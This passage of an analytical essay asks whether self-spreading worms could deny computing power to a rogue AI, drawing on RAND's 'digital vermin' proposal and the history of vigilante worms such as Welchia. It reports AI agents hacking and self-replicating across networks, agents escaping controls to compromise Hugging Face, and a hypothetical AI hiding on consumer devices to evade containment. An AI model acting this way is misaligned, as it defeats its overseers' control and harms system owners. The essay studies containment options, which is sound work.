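# Could self-propagating code reliably deny computing power? The record of vigilante worms

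## The proposal to deny computing power to a rogue AI, and how to judge it

Compute denial means stopping an AI system by taking away the processing power it runs on. This is usually done by physical or administrative means, such as an operator switching off servers, a utility cutting the electricity to a building, or a cloud company closing an account. Some analysts have also considered doing it through software alone, by releasing a program that copies itself from computer to computer and occupies, disables or corrupts the machines that a dangerous AI depends on. Nobody has publicly shown such a program working against an AI, but there is a history of self-spreading programs to consult. People have released some for purposes they thought good, and governments and criminals have released others for their own purposes.

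A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. A host is any computer or device that a worm can run on, such as a server, an office PC or a camera, and it is susceptible if the worm can still infect it. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator can command. Defenders sometimes cut off the operator with a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the infected machines' messages instead. A vigilante worm is one that its author releases for a purpose the author calls good, without the consent of the machines' owners. Other writers call it a white worm, benevolent worm or nematode. Some vigilante worms are patching worms, which close the security hole they came in through. An anti-worm is meant to remove or outrun another particular worm.

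Compute is the processing power that a program needs to run, which for a large AI model comes mainly from specialised chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that most of it is in large data centres. A worm could therefore infect many hosts, such as a million home cameras, and take away almost no compute that a large model would have used.

### The RAND scenario

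The plainest published version of the proposal is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer defined a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended, and a rogue AI as the system responsible. He considered only the worst case, in which the AI has spread across the world's computers, or soon will, and the authorities have already concluded that it threatens an imminent catastrophe for people at large and for the continuity of the US government. The AI may also have some control over important physical systems and be able to keep running without human maintainers.

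Part of this premise now has experimental support. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether AI models could copy a working model onto other machines across a network. When the model to be copied was Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. A successful copy could make further copies. The target machines were vulnerable, so these rates do not measure how fast a model would spread through well-maintained networks.

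Vermeer looked for remedies with global reach that the United States could use alone and at short notice, which excluded local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre. Three options remained. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimated that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. The effect on equipment inside buildings would be uncertain, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Another option is to shut down the internet, but this would have to overcome more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned submarine cables and extensive private cabling, and even then it would only contain the AI. The third option, which includes self-spreading code, is "tool AI", by which Vermeer meant narrow models designed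 with restricted agency or none.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Digital vermin is RAND's name for a hypothetical self-replicating program that would compete with a rogue AI for compute wherever the AI had spread. Vermeer credited the concept to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. It rests on an ecological analogy in which the world's computers are a habitat, the rogue AI is a new species on its way to dominating it, and the vermin are a pest that people introduce on purpose to eat the same food. Vermeer also compared vermin to self-replicating cryptojacking programs, which use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that vermin would use the processing power for useless calculations.

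The program would need at least three properties:

1. It can break into new systems, stay there and run.
2. It can modify itself well enough to settle in new environments and compete with the AI.
3. Ideally, it carries a kill switch, a built-in means of halting or removing it after the crisis.

Vermeer more or less took the ability to break in for granted, because the rogue AI in this scenario already has it and human defenders could presumably have it too. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI that has taken over a machine may close the way it got in. Vermeer acknowledged in a footnote that the argument depends on the AI not having done this. Vermeer was also unsure whether the vermin could compete, since they would have to adapt faster than the AI could act against them, and a sufficiently capable AI might eradicate them.

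Vermeer gave two reasons for treating the kill switch as optional. In an emergency of this size, impeding the AI by any means could matter more than recovery. The AI might also discover the kill switch and use it to turn the vermin off. Both reasons make sense within the scenario, where the authorities are sure from the start what they face.

Real officials might not be sure that a rogue AI is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played members of the US National Security Council during a vast cyberattack. They learned only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Until then they favoured incompatible responses, depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. Many also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively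 to an AI that had already spread so widely. If a government misidentified the culprit and released vermin without a kill switch, it could not undo the mistake.

Hunter/killer AI, Vermeer's other tool, would seek out the rogue AI on the systems it had reached and remove it. The hunter would also have to break into systems, and it would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control or sharing human aims. Vermeer suspected that it could not be both strong enough and under control, since a restrained AI may lose to an unrestrained one. The hunter might still have one advantage, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to take compute from hijacked devices.

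Vermeer concluded that tools of this type look more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, both very poor options, but called them "highly speculative" and warned that they bring risks of their own. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer told the journalist Joshua Keating that once a malevolent AI has spread around the globe, "we have only bad options left to us." Keating recalled the cane toads that people brought to Australia in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles and killed many other species. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Keating that using AI to keep AI in check seemed even less feasible than Vermeer's paper suggests.

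Gruetzemacher (2026), one of the paper's peer reviewers, has since proposed a smaller role for digital vermin. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response to a rogue AI into containment and neutralisation. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Neutralisation removes whatever remains before anybody switches those things back on. Digital vermin cannot cut the AI off from these things at once, so Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful in neutralisation. This is sensible, but containment may involve shutting down networks, and a worm needs a working network to spread.

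### Hijacked machines and guarded data centres

Discussions of compute denial can conflate two different targets. Vermeer's rogue AI runs on many machines that belong to other people, some of whom will not know it is there. A state or company building a dangerous system, by contrast, usually does so in a data centre with an address, guards and a security staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who are concerned with data centres, argue that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a model's training or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and then physical attack and wider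 hostilities. They liken the covert stage to Stuxnet, the state-made worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. None of these steps requires code that spreads by itself, though. The saboteur is supposed to know the target in advance, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their projects to inspection so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only serves consumers.

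If the location of a rogue AI's hardware is known, there are simpler ways to stop it than a worm, although they are less dependable than they sound. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that a power cut best suits a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. However, they find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully order one quickly, and that in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Developers also have their own emergency procedures. OpenAI rebuilt its procedures after some of its AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they can identify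 it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A worm aimed at a known data centre would have to work better than these methods, which at least act on the intended machines.

The practical problem also depends on where the AI is running. If it is on hijacked machines, the difficulty is reaching enough of them, because there are many hosts in many countries and any that are missed can let the AI spread again. The hosts in a data centre are fewer and better defended, so the difficulty is getting in, although damaging a small part of the facility might be enough. Self-spreading code helps to reach many machines but is much less help in getting into a data centre, so a worm's success against one target is only weak evidence about the other.

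A crisis could also shift from one target to the other. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has gained its independence but still depends on identifiable computers and networks. The plain methods might work during that window, and vermin are proposed for use after it closes.

### What "reliably" has to mean

A program that works once by luck is not reliable. For compute denial, reliability has to cover at least five things, and we can check each against what happened to a real worm.

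The most obvious criterion is how much of the target the program reaches, because even a small remnant can grow back. Suppose that the copies of a rogue AI double in number every day, that a worm clears 90 per cent of them, and that the cleared machines remain open to the AI. The AI returns to its former size in a little over three days, because log₂ 10 is about 3.3. If the worm clears 99 per cent, the AI still recovers in less than a week, since log₂ 100 is about 6.6. The daily doubling is an invented figure, but with any constant doubling time, each tenfold cut in the surviving copies adds the same delay. The delay is useful only if people can do something with it.

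A worm should therefore be judged separately on how long its effect lasts and how far it reaches. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment too early would bring back the original problem. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs of relaxation and then reassembles it. Against such an AI, a worm that permanently closes a security hole is far more useful than one that only keeps a machine busy until its owner restarts it.

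The proposal should also be judged on collateral damage, which is harm to machines, networks or people that were not the target. It is hard to see how vermin could avoid this on hijacked machines, because the AI and the rightful owner share a processor. If an AI has quietly taken a tenth of a hospital server's capacity, vermin that deny the AI computing power will probably deny it to the hospital as well.

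The last two tests are whether the people who release the program can stop it and whether somebody else can take it over. These tests conflict, because an opponent might find any channel that the program's makers could use to halt it. This was Vermeer's second reason for omitting a kill switch. Even without one, a rogue AI might exploit the program in some other way, and anyone who obtains a copy of the code can study it, change it and release it again.

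How well a program must do on each test depends on the target. A government facing the catastrophe in Vermeer's scenario might accept heavy collateral damage and a worm that nobody could recall in exchange for wide reach. A government trying to disable one project in a rival state could accept neither, because damage to hospitals or third countries could start the wider conflict that Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid.

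### Why vigilante worms are the best evidence, and where they fall short

Nobody can test digital vermin at full scale, because the only place to do it is the internet that everybody uses. Vigilante worms are the nearest thing to a trial. Their creators released them on live networks, without the owners' consent, to act against another worm or a class of insecure devices, and outsiders could observe the results. The classic example is Welchia, a 2003 worm that removed the Blaster worm. State-made worms such as Fast16 and Stuxnet add evidence about chosen targets, and criminal malware that competes for AI hardware adds evidence about compute itself.

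The comparison has several weaknesses, and they do not all bias it in the same direction. Most of the infected hosts were old or simple machines, and few had chips that a large AI model could use, so the number of hosts a worm infected is a poor guide to how much compute it could have denied. Amateurs wrote many of the worms. A government with skilled engineers and time for testing might avoid some of their mistakes, so the old cases may make the idea look worse than it is. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because a worm that succeeded unnoticed or died out at once would have left little trace.

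The most serious weakness of the old evidence is that the vigilante worms' opponents could not adapt. Blaster and similar worms followed fixed instructions, so they could not work out why they were losing hosts, devise a new defence or pretend to be gone. Gruetzemacher treats deliberate and accidental losses of control as separate problems because an adversary adapts to the measures against it. A vigilante worm's success against a fixed program therefore offers little assurance about a contest with a capable AI. A failure against a fixed program counts more heavily against the idea, unless it came from careless work that a better team would have avoided. The evidence of harm to bystanders perhaps carries over best, because overloaded networks and disabled devices result from what the worm does to its hosts, whether or not the opponent can think.

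## Early self-spreading programs and the dispute over useful viruses

The first self-spreading programs were research tools that their creators had permission to run. They are useful evidence about whether self-spreading code can be controlled, because their creators had almost every advantage that a vigilante worm's creator lacks.

### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper to show that a running program could move from one computer to another. It ran on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. According to Shoch and Hupp's *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), Creeper would start to print a file, stop, move itself and its data to another machine and carry on there. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes copied itself instead of moving. Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which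 moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and shut them down.

In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson said that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, that their operators were collaborators in the project, and that it caused no unintended problems. Neither program had to break in, because both travelled through software that the operators had agreed to install. Tomlinson had considered that a bug might make Creeper copy itself for ever, but he said the motive for Reaper was "purely to get the satisfaction of having done it". His account contradicts popular retellings in which Reaper rescues the network from an infestation.

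One difficulty Tomlinson saw was how Reaper would detect that it had finished. With about 28 hosts, it could keep a list and visit them all, unless the network became disconnected. Nobody would have such a list of hijacked machines running a rogue AI. Tomlinson doubted that a modern Reaper could practically clear malicious programs from today's networks, though he said he had thought about the question for only 45 seconds. Any success Reaper had was against a harmless program that Tomlinson had helped to write.

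### The Xerox PARC worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 computers sat idle for long periods, especially at night. They wanted to use the idle computers as one large machine. Each of their worms was a single computation divided into segments that ran on different computers. The segments exchanged messages, and if one stopped responding, the others searched for an idle computer to run a replacement.

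Shoch and Hupp designed their worms to spread to a computer only if it replied that it was free and then accepted a request to restart and load the program. They also left out the software needed to write to a local disk, so that they could assure users that their files were safe.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test its control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If somebody restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit and could no longer start properly, so the surviving segments kept searching for replacement machines and crashing them. Nobody could tell which machines still held a working segment, and some machines were in locked rooms.

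Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a network message that halted every running worm. It worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building. They could not receive anything over the network, so somebody had to walk up to each one and restart it. Even a kill switch that works perfectly stops only the copies still running and does not repair the damage they have done.

A worm could also grow too large even if no copy was corrupted. Suppose a worm has two segments and somebody disconnects the cable between them. Each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement on another machine, so when the cable is reconnected there are two worms on four machines. This matters for compute denial because the authorities might cut networks while their own worm was running, and the cut would also block any message telling the worm to stop.

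Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and made any segment that kept missing reports from the others shut itself down. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher", which could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limits. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until someone stopped them, in one case after more than a month. People can evidently control a self-spreading program, but Shoch and Hupp managed it only after a serious failure, on a network they could monitor and with machines that accepted the worms.

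### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that broke into internet computers without permission through software flaws and weak passwords. Morris said it was not meant to do damage, but a federal court later convicted him of a crime for releasing it.

The damage came from a misjudged safeguard. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and attract attention, so the worm checked for an existing copy. Because an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking the sign of a copy, Morris made the worm ignore the result some of the time, expecting surplus copies to be rare. But infected machines tried to infect one another much more often than he had expected, and the copies piled up until the hosts had little processing power left for their users. Peter Yee, who was at the University of California, Berkeley,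 that night, recalls in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* that the computers "were all getting slower and slower".

Morris weakened the restraint so that opponents could not exploit it. Vermeer treats a kill switch as optional partly for the same reason.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure comes from the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, whose *Computer Security* (1989) gives only an upper limit, "up to 6,000" within hours. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) puts the whole network at over 60,000 computers. If both estimates are right, the worm reached at most about a tenth of the internet, although it disrupted most of the country's major research centres.

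The Morris worm in effect denied compute by accident, since it used up its hosts' processing power on useless copies of itself. GAO found that university experts had removed it from most sites within two days, and that it had taken up processing and staff time but done no permanent damage. According to court documents that eWeek cites, cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site. The experts had not prepared for such a worm, so a capable AI might recover faster.

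Morris also had no way to call the worm back. A friend posted an anonymous apology with advice on stopping it, but the congested network delayed the message until it was of little use. Some organisations, including the US Department of Defense, disconnected themselves as a precaution. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, a witness named Allman says this cut the main channel people used to communicate and so prolonged the recovery.

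### Cohen's case for benevolent viruses

Unlike a worm, a virus copies itself into other programs, but people arguing about useful self-spreading code often used "virus" for both. Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist who did some of the first academic experiments with viruses in 1983, thought that viruses could do good. He did not mean that people should release them on strangers' computers. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), he stresses that the administrators of the test systems had consented to the experiments.

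Cohen made the argument at length in a 1991 paper, *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*. Cohen complained that "we have not adequately considered the potential for beneficial uses", in a passage quoted by USC Viterbi, an American engineering school. The main example was the maintenance virus, which would do routine chores for system administrators, such as deleting old files and checking for errors. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes a more ambitious version, in which lasting programs move around a network and add computers as needed, much as the PARC worms did.

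Cohen's maintenance virus had several safeguards. It would run only on a machine where the user had placed a particular file as an invitation, and administrators could stop it by removing these files. Copies that did too little work would be killed, which was supposed to limit their numbers. WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and leeches* (2008) reports that anti-malware researchers generally reacted to the benevolent virus with distaste.

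### Bontchev's objections and conditions

In 1994, Vesselin Bontchev of the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center published the fullest reply, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* He had asked members of an online virus forum why they disliked the idea of useful viruses, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Two were psychological: users want to feel in control of their machines, and the word "virus" already frightens them. The other ten were technical, ethical or legal.

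| Kind | Objection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Control | The author cannot predict where the program will go |
| Technical | Recognition | Defences cannot easily tell a good virus from a bad one, and false alarms are costly |
| Technical | Wasted resources | Copies use up storage, memory and processing time |
| Technical | Bugs | The author cannot easily recall or correct faulty copies |
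| Technical | Compatibility | The program may disrupt software or machines that the author never tested |
| Technical | Effectiveness | A program that does not copy itself could do the same job |
| Ethical and legal | Unauthorised changes | The program alters other people's data without permission |
| Ethical and legal | Copyright and ownership | Altering software may void the user's rights, including technical support |
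| Ethical and legal | Misuse | An attacker can add harmful code to a good virus |
| Ethical and legal | Responsibility | Irresponsible virus writers gain an excuse |

Programmers had written several "anti-virus viruses", early relatives of the anti-worm, to find and remove other viruses. Bontchev judged that the idea failed on all ten objections in the table, and users considered these programs as unwelcome as the viruses they removed. Cohen's maintenance virus did better because it spread only by invitation. But it did not verify that an invitation was genuine, an attacker could easily alter the program, and each machine could already delete its own temporary files without a virus.

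Bontchev nevertheless thought that a useful self-spreading program was possible. Kelman (1997), in *The Regulation of Virus Research and the Prosecution for Unlawful Research?*, lists the four conditions:

- It waits for an active invitation before it installs itself.
- It proves its identity to the system by strong cryptographic means.
- It is self-contained and does not modify other programs, which makes it a worm.
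- Nobody calls it a virus.

An active invitation is one that the user sends out. If programs instead moved around the network checking for permission, as Cohen's would have done, their checks might overload it. In Bontchev's scheme, a copy arrives only after an administrator has read a signed announcement, decided that the program would be useful and published a signed request. The administrator can later shut the program down with another signed message.

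Bontchev's best example was a company network that checks each computer's virus scanner at login and offers to install the latest version. Users who refuse cannot use the network. Most people would call this a software update, and Bontchev thought that much of the dispute with Cohen came from different definitions of a virus. Cohen's mathematical definition was so broad that it covered a file manager used to copy itself.

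Kelman, a legal commentator at the London School of Economics, drew a harsher conclusion from the same conditions. Kelman compared a good virus to high-alumina cement, which is safe if builders mix and cure it properly. Britain had banned it from construction because some builders would not. Kelman argued that if the safeguards have to be perfect, no virus is safe in practice. That conclusion is too strong if it covers login updates, but it is a fair warning about programs that can spread beyond the network where they started.

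### What the owner's consent would change

If a computer's owner consents to a virus, that answers the objection to unauthorised changes and eases the worry about trust, but it doesn't bind third parties. Bontchev describes a partially sighted lawyer whose computer caught a fairly harmless virus. The maker of the lawyer's large-print software refused all support until the virus was removed, and would probably have refused even if the lawyer had agreed to have the virus.

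The objections about control, bugs and compatibility also remain. The users at PARC had agreed to take part, but the worm still crashed 100 machines. Asking permission can even create a hazard. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer whose urgent task is delayed by a virus's request for permission to infect the program.

An owner can also be wrong about where a permitted worm will go. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, consider a worm restricted to an organisation's internal addresses. Many organisations use the same internal addresses, so if an infected laptop joins another company's network, the worm may treat the computers there as permitted targets.

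Whether consent prevents misuse depends on how the program gets in. Under Bontchev's scheme, a thief who copied the program would still have to persuade people to invite it. But a thief who copied a worm that breaks in would have a working way into other people's machines, whatever its author intended.

Consent strengthens the objection about effectiveness. Weaver and Ellis point out that anyone who can install software to admit a friendly worm could instead install a patch-management system, which updates every enrolled machine and no others. Such a system is easier to test than a worm and can be faster because it does not have to search for machines.

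The question came up again in 2008, when Microsoft researchers studied worm-like ways of distributing updates. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008) said that the work had reopened an "age-old debate". Microsoft tried to dispel the rumour that it was developing such worms. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already objected to the general idea. His *Benevolent Worms* (2008) argues that good software distribution lets people choose what they install, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and tracks what is installed where. Making a worm a better means of distribution, by giving people more choice or a way to uninstall, makes it spread less well.

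Self-replication therefore has its clearest advantage on machines that the worm's author has no authority to manage, where the objections about consent also apply in full. The hijacked machines in Vermeer's scenario are an example. Many of their owners might agree to a worm if someone could ask them, but the worm would still have to break in if the AI controlled what the machine accepted, because Bontchev's invitations and stop messages work only on a machine that its owner still controls.

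## Welchia, the 2003 worm that removed Blaster

In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi, a patching worm that deleted Blaster from Windows computers and tried to close the security hole Blaster had used. *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* (Fisher, 2003) mentions an earlier patching worm, Cheese, which tried in 2001 to repair Linux machines that another worm had infected. Welchia is much better documented because several large organisations had to explain publicly what it had done to them.

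### The Blaster outbreak

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw in the Windows service that lets a program on one computer request work from another, and published a patch. Many owners did not install it. Blaster began to spread through the flaw on 11 August. It made computers restart, and its author had programmed it to flood a Microsoft update site with requests on 16 August. That attack failed because, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, Microsoft had moved the update service to another address and shut down the old one.

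A team from the University of Michigan and the security company Arbor Networks tracked the outbreak by monitoring a block of about 16 million unused internet addresses. No legitimate computer used these addresses, so most messages sent to them came from worms or other unwanted probing. In the first few hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, and on the busiest day the team recorded about 106,000 addresses sending probes. Adam Putnam, who chaired the congressional hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Worm and Virus Defense* (2004), gave a higher estimate, saying that Blaster had infected more than 400,000 computers in under five days.

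The Blaster activity that the team observed began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak. It halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days, as people patched or disconnected their machines and organisations changed their network rules, and then levelled off. Welchia did not appear until 18 August, so it played no part in Blaster's steepest decline.

### What Welchia did on a host

*Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004) lists Welchia's steps in order. When the worm started on a computer, it looked for an existing copy of itself and stopped if it found one, so copies did not pile up on one machine as the Morris worm's had. It then installed itself, shut down Blaster and checked the date. If the year was 2004 or later, it removed itself. Otherwise it downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, if the computer lacked it, and began searching for more hosts. It also restarted the computer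 to finish installing the patch.

The antivirus company F-Secure found that Welchia tried to download only the English, Korean and two Chinese versions of the patch. Welchia could presumably remove Blaster from a computer running Windows in French, German or Japanese but leave the computer open to reinfection.

Welchia also spread through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web-server software. Vincent Weafer of the antivirus company Symantec pointed out in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that it could therefore infect servers whose owners had already fixed the flaw Blaster used.

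Welchia's code contained a message that never appeared on the screen. According to F-Secure, the message included the words "I love my wife & baby" and "2004 will remove myself", and an apology to somebody called zhongli.

### Why its search traffic did more harm than Blaster's

Every worm has to find new hosts, and its search traffic uses up network capacity. Blaster searched slowly, with ordinary connection requests, while Welchia began by rapidly sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is at a given address. Weaver and Ellis blame a faulty search routine for flooding the local network with traffic that did not slow down during congestion.

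Much of this traffic stayed close to the infected machine. Donelan explains in *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*, a presentation to network operators, that Welchia searched the address blocks around its host as well as selected ranges elsewhere. Some networks therefore suffered much more than others, and people monitoring distant unused addresses would have missed many of the infections. An organisation with a well-protected internet connection could still have its internal network overwhelmed, for example after an employee brought in an infected laptop.

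Welchia's repair added to the network load, because many PCs in a large company might try to download Microsoft's patch at the same time. Time reports that this traffic brought networks down. David Perry of the antivirus company Trend Micro told the magazine, "Virus writers don't do quality assurance." Testing would have helped, but a trial on a few machines might have missed this problem, because the congestion appears only when many hosts search and download at once.

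The search also affected individual computers. In CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, Rodney Murphy of the Kentucky Governor's Office for Technology said it could slow a workstation until the effect was "no different than shutting a PC down". Digital vermin are supposed to slow a rogue AI in a similar way, but much of what Welchia consumed was network capacity rather than processing power. An AI that ran on one machine and rarely used the network might have been barely affected. Congestion would hinder an AI spread over many machines more, but it would also hinder any worm that still had to reach those machines over the same network.

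Congestion also delayed the Blaster cleanup that Welchia was supposed to help with. Weafer said that because of it, administrators could not reach important servers and had to go from desk to desk disinfecting machines by hand.

### The Navy and Marine Corps intranet

The most serious documented disruption was on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a single network that the contractor EDS was building for both services. It had 96,815 users at the time, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). The Navy confirmed that Welchia struck at 3:05 p.m. on 18 August, the day the worm appeared, and affected only the unclassified part of the network.

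Accounts differ on how badly Welchia disrupted the Navy's network. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs and clogged e-mail and some shared drives. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the programme, compared the effect to an unintended denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system with traffic, but said that the Navy never shut the network down. A spokesman for EDS told IT World Canada that it was inaccurate to describe the network as "down or broken", and that users had experienced intermittent delays.

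The often-repeated claim that three quarters of the network became unusable has weaker support and is unconfirmed. Weaver (2003) took it from an article in the trade magazine Network World and passed it on to a security mailing list, qualified with "reportedly". Fifty thousand PCs would be about half of the network if each user had one, but the two figures may measure different things, since a network can be too slow for web pages and still deliver some e-mail. It is safe to say that Welchia seriously disrupted tens of thousands of users.

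The Navy's case is awkward for defenders of patching worms because Welchia had no Blaster infection to remove. The Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster and had kept it out. The only benefit Welchia could offer was the patch, which the Navy was about to install anyway after testing it for side effects. Christopher said it would have been nice to have sent the patch out two days earlier.

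The Navy recovered from Welchia by using its authority over the machines. Symantec published the means to detect the worm late on Monday, and EDS began installing it within minutes. A Navy official told French (2003), in *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak*, that being able to send software to every workstation had contained the infection very quickly. This was the managed distribution that Weaver and Ellis recommend instead of a worm.

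### Visa checks, check-in desks and cash machines

In September Welchia reached the US State Department. For about nine hours on a Tuesday, consular staff could not issue visas because the system that checks applicants against records of suspected terrorists and criminals was unavailable. The department confirmed the outage and said Welchia was on its network, but its spokespeople disagreed about whether the worm had infected the checking system. Mary Swann said in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* that it had not, and that staff had cut the system off as a precaution. A department spokesperson quoted in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* said that staff had detected the worm in that system.

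On either account, the outage would not have happened without Welchia. Swann's version is perhaps more instructive, because it means that a worm can cause an outage without touching the service, if the owners shut it down while they find out what has happened. They cannot know on the first day that an intruder is friendly, and it would be reckless to assume so. The practical effect was limited, however, and a US embassy spokeswoman in Seoul called it "not a major problem" in CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*.

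The link to Air Canada is less certain. The airline confirmed that a virus had slowed its check-in systems across the country on 19 August and affected its Toronto call centre. According to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*, staff had to check in passengers by hand. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* adds that the virus did not attack flight operations systems. In these reports, the airline's spokeswomen mention only a virus. The journalists identify it as the "white hat" worm, and an executive of the antivirus company Panda Software explains that this was a name for Welchia. The attribution is probably right, because the date and the symptoms fit.

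Diebold, a maker of cash machines, confirmed that Welchia had infected machines at two financial institutions in August (Poulsen, 2003, *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*). It would not identify the institutions or say how many machines were involved. The infected machines sent so much search traffic that the banks' security systems automatically cut them off, and technicians cleaned many of them the same day. Diebold had failed to install a patch that had been available for more than a month. Even so, one of its executives was not aware of any Blaster infections on its machines, so Welchia may have infected machines that Blaster had not.

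Other damage from Welchia is harder to separate from Blaster's. A survey of 19 research universities found that they spent an average of $299,579 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants, but this figure does not show how much of the work was due to Welchia.

### How much of Blaster it removed

Nobody appears to have published a count of the machines that Welchia successfully patched. F-Secure says only that the patching was "not always successful" and advises people who remove Welchia to check whether the patch is installed. As far as the published analyses show, the worm did not report back to its author, who may therefore not have known how well it was working.

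The Michigan team's measurements also cannot show how many Blaster infections Welchia removed. The number of hosts the team observed rose when Welchia appeared, probably because both worms probed the same Windows service. An increase in Welchia infections could therefore hide a decrease in Blaster infections.

Welchia also could not easily help some hosts. Weaver and Ellis note that Blaster's break-in left a Windows 2000 machine immune to another attack through the same hole. This immunity presumably lasted until somebody restarted the machine. The way Blaster entered therefore kept rivals out of some machines, though its author may not have intended this.

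Blaster survived into the following year. In August and September 2004 the Michigan team again monitored its unused addresses and recorded probes from more than 200,000 addresses belonging to Blaster-infected machines. Some machines change address from day to day, so this count overstates the number of infected computers. The team also counted small blocks of neighbouring addresses and found infections in about 90,000 of them. On the busiest day it recorded 4,100 addresses, about 4 per cent of the 106,000 at the height of the outbreak.

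Welchia cannot be credited with much of the 96 per cent fall, because Blaster's rapid decline came before Welchia and people continued to patch and replace computers for a year afterwards. According to Donelan's presentation, the number of unpatched computers generally decays with a half-life, publicity and telephone calls to owners do little to speed this up, and the number never reaches zero.

Blaster survived partly by moving to new hosts as people cleaned or switched off the old ones. The Michigan team compared the two years by small blocks of addresses and found that 73 per cent of the infected addresses in 2004 were in blocks where it had seen no infection during the outbreak. A patching worm can protect only the machines it reaches while it is active, so it cannot help a computer connected the following spring with an old, unpatched copy of Windows.

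Microsoft's figures suggest that many more computers were still infected. The company released a tool to remove Blaster in January 2004, and by April Microsoft had found the worm on more than 16 million systems that connected to its update service, according to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*. About 8 million of them had used the service to remove the worm and install the patch. The Michigan team saw very little change in January. It could not fully explain the discrepancy, but neither its own monitoring nor a separate collection of firewall records detected any infection attempts from nearly 95 per cent of the internet's networks. If Microsoft's count is even roughly right, Blaster was still on millions of computers several months after Welchia's release.

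Welchia may still have helped. It probably removed Blaster from many of the hosts it entered, and wherever the patch worked, the protection would have lasted after the worm was gone. Nobody can say how many more Blaster infections there would have been without Welchia. But the measurements show no sign that it sped up Blaster's decline, and it clearly did not eliminate Blaster.

The small remnant of Blaster infections did not grow into another outbreak. A rogue AI could look for other vulnerabilities, but Blaster could exploit only one, and a growing share of owners had patched it.

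### The self-removal date

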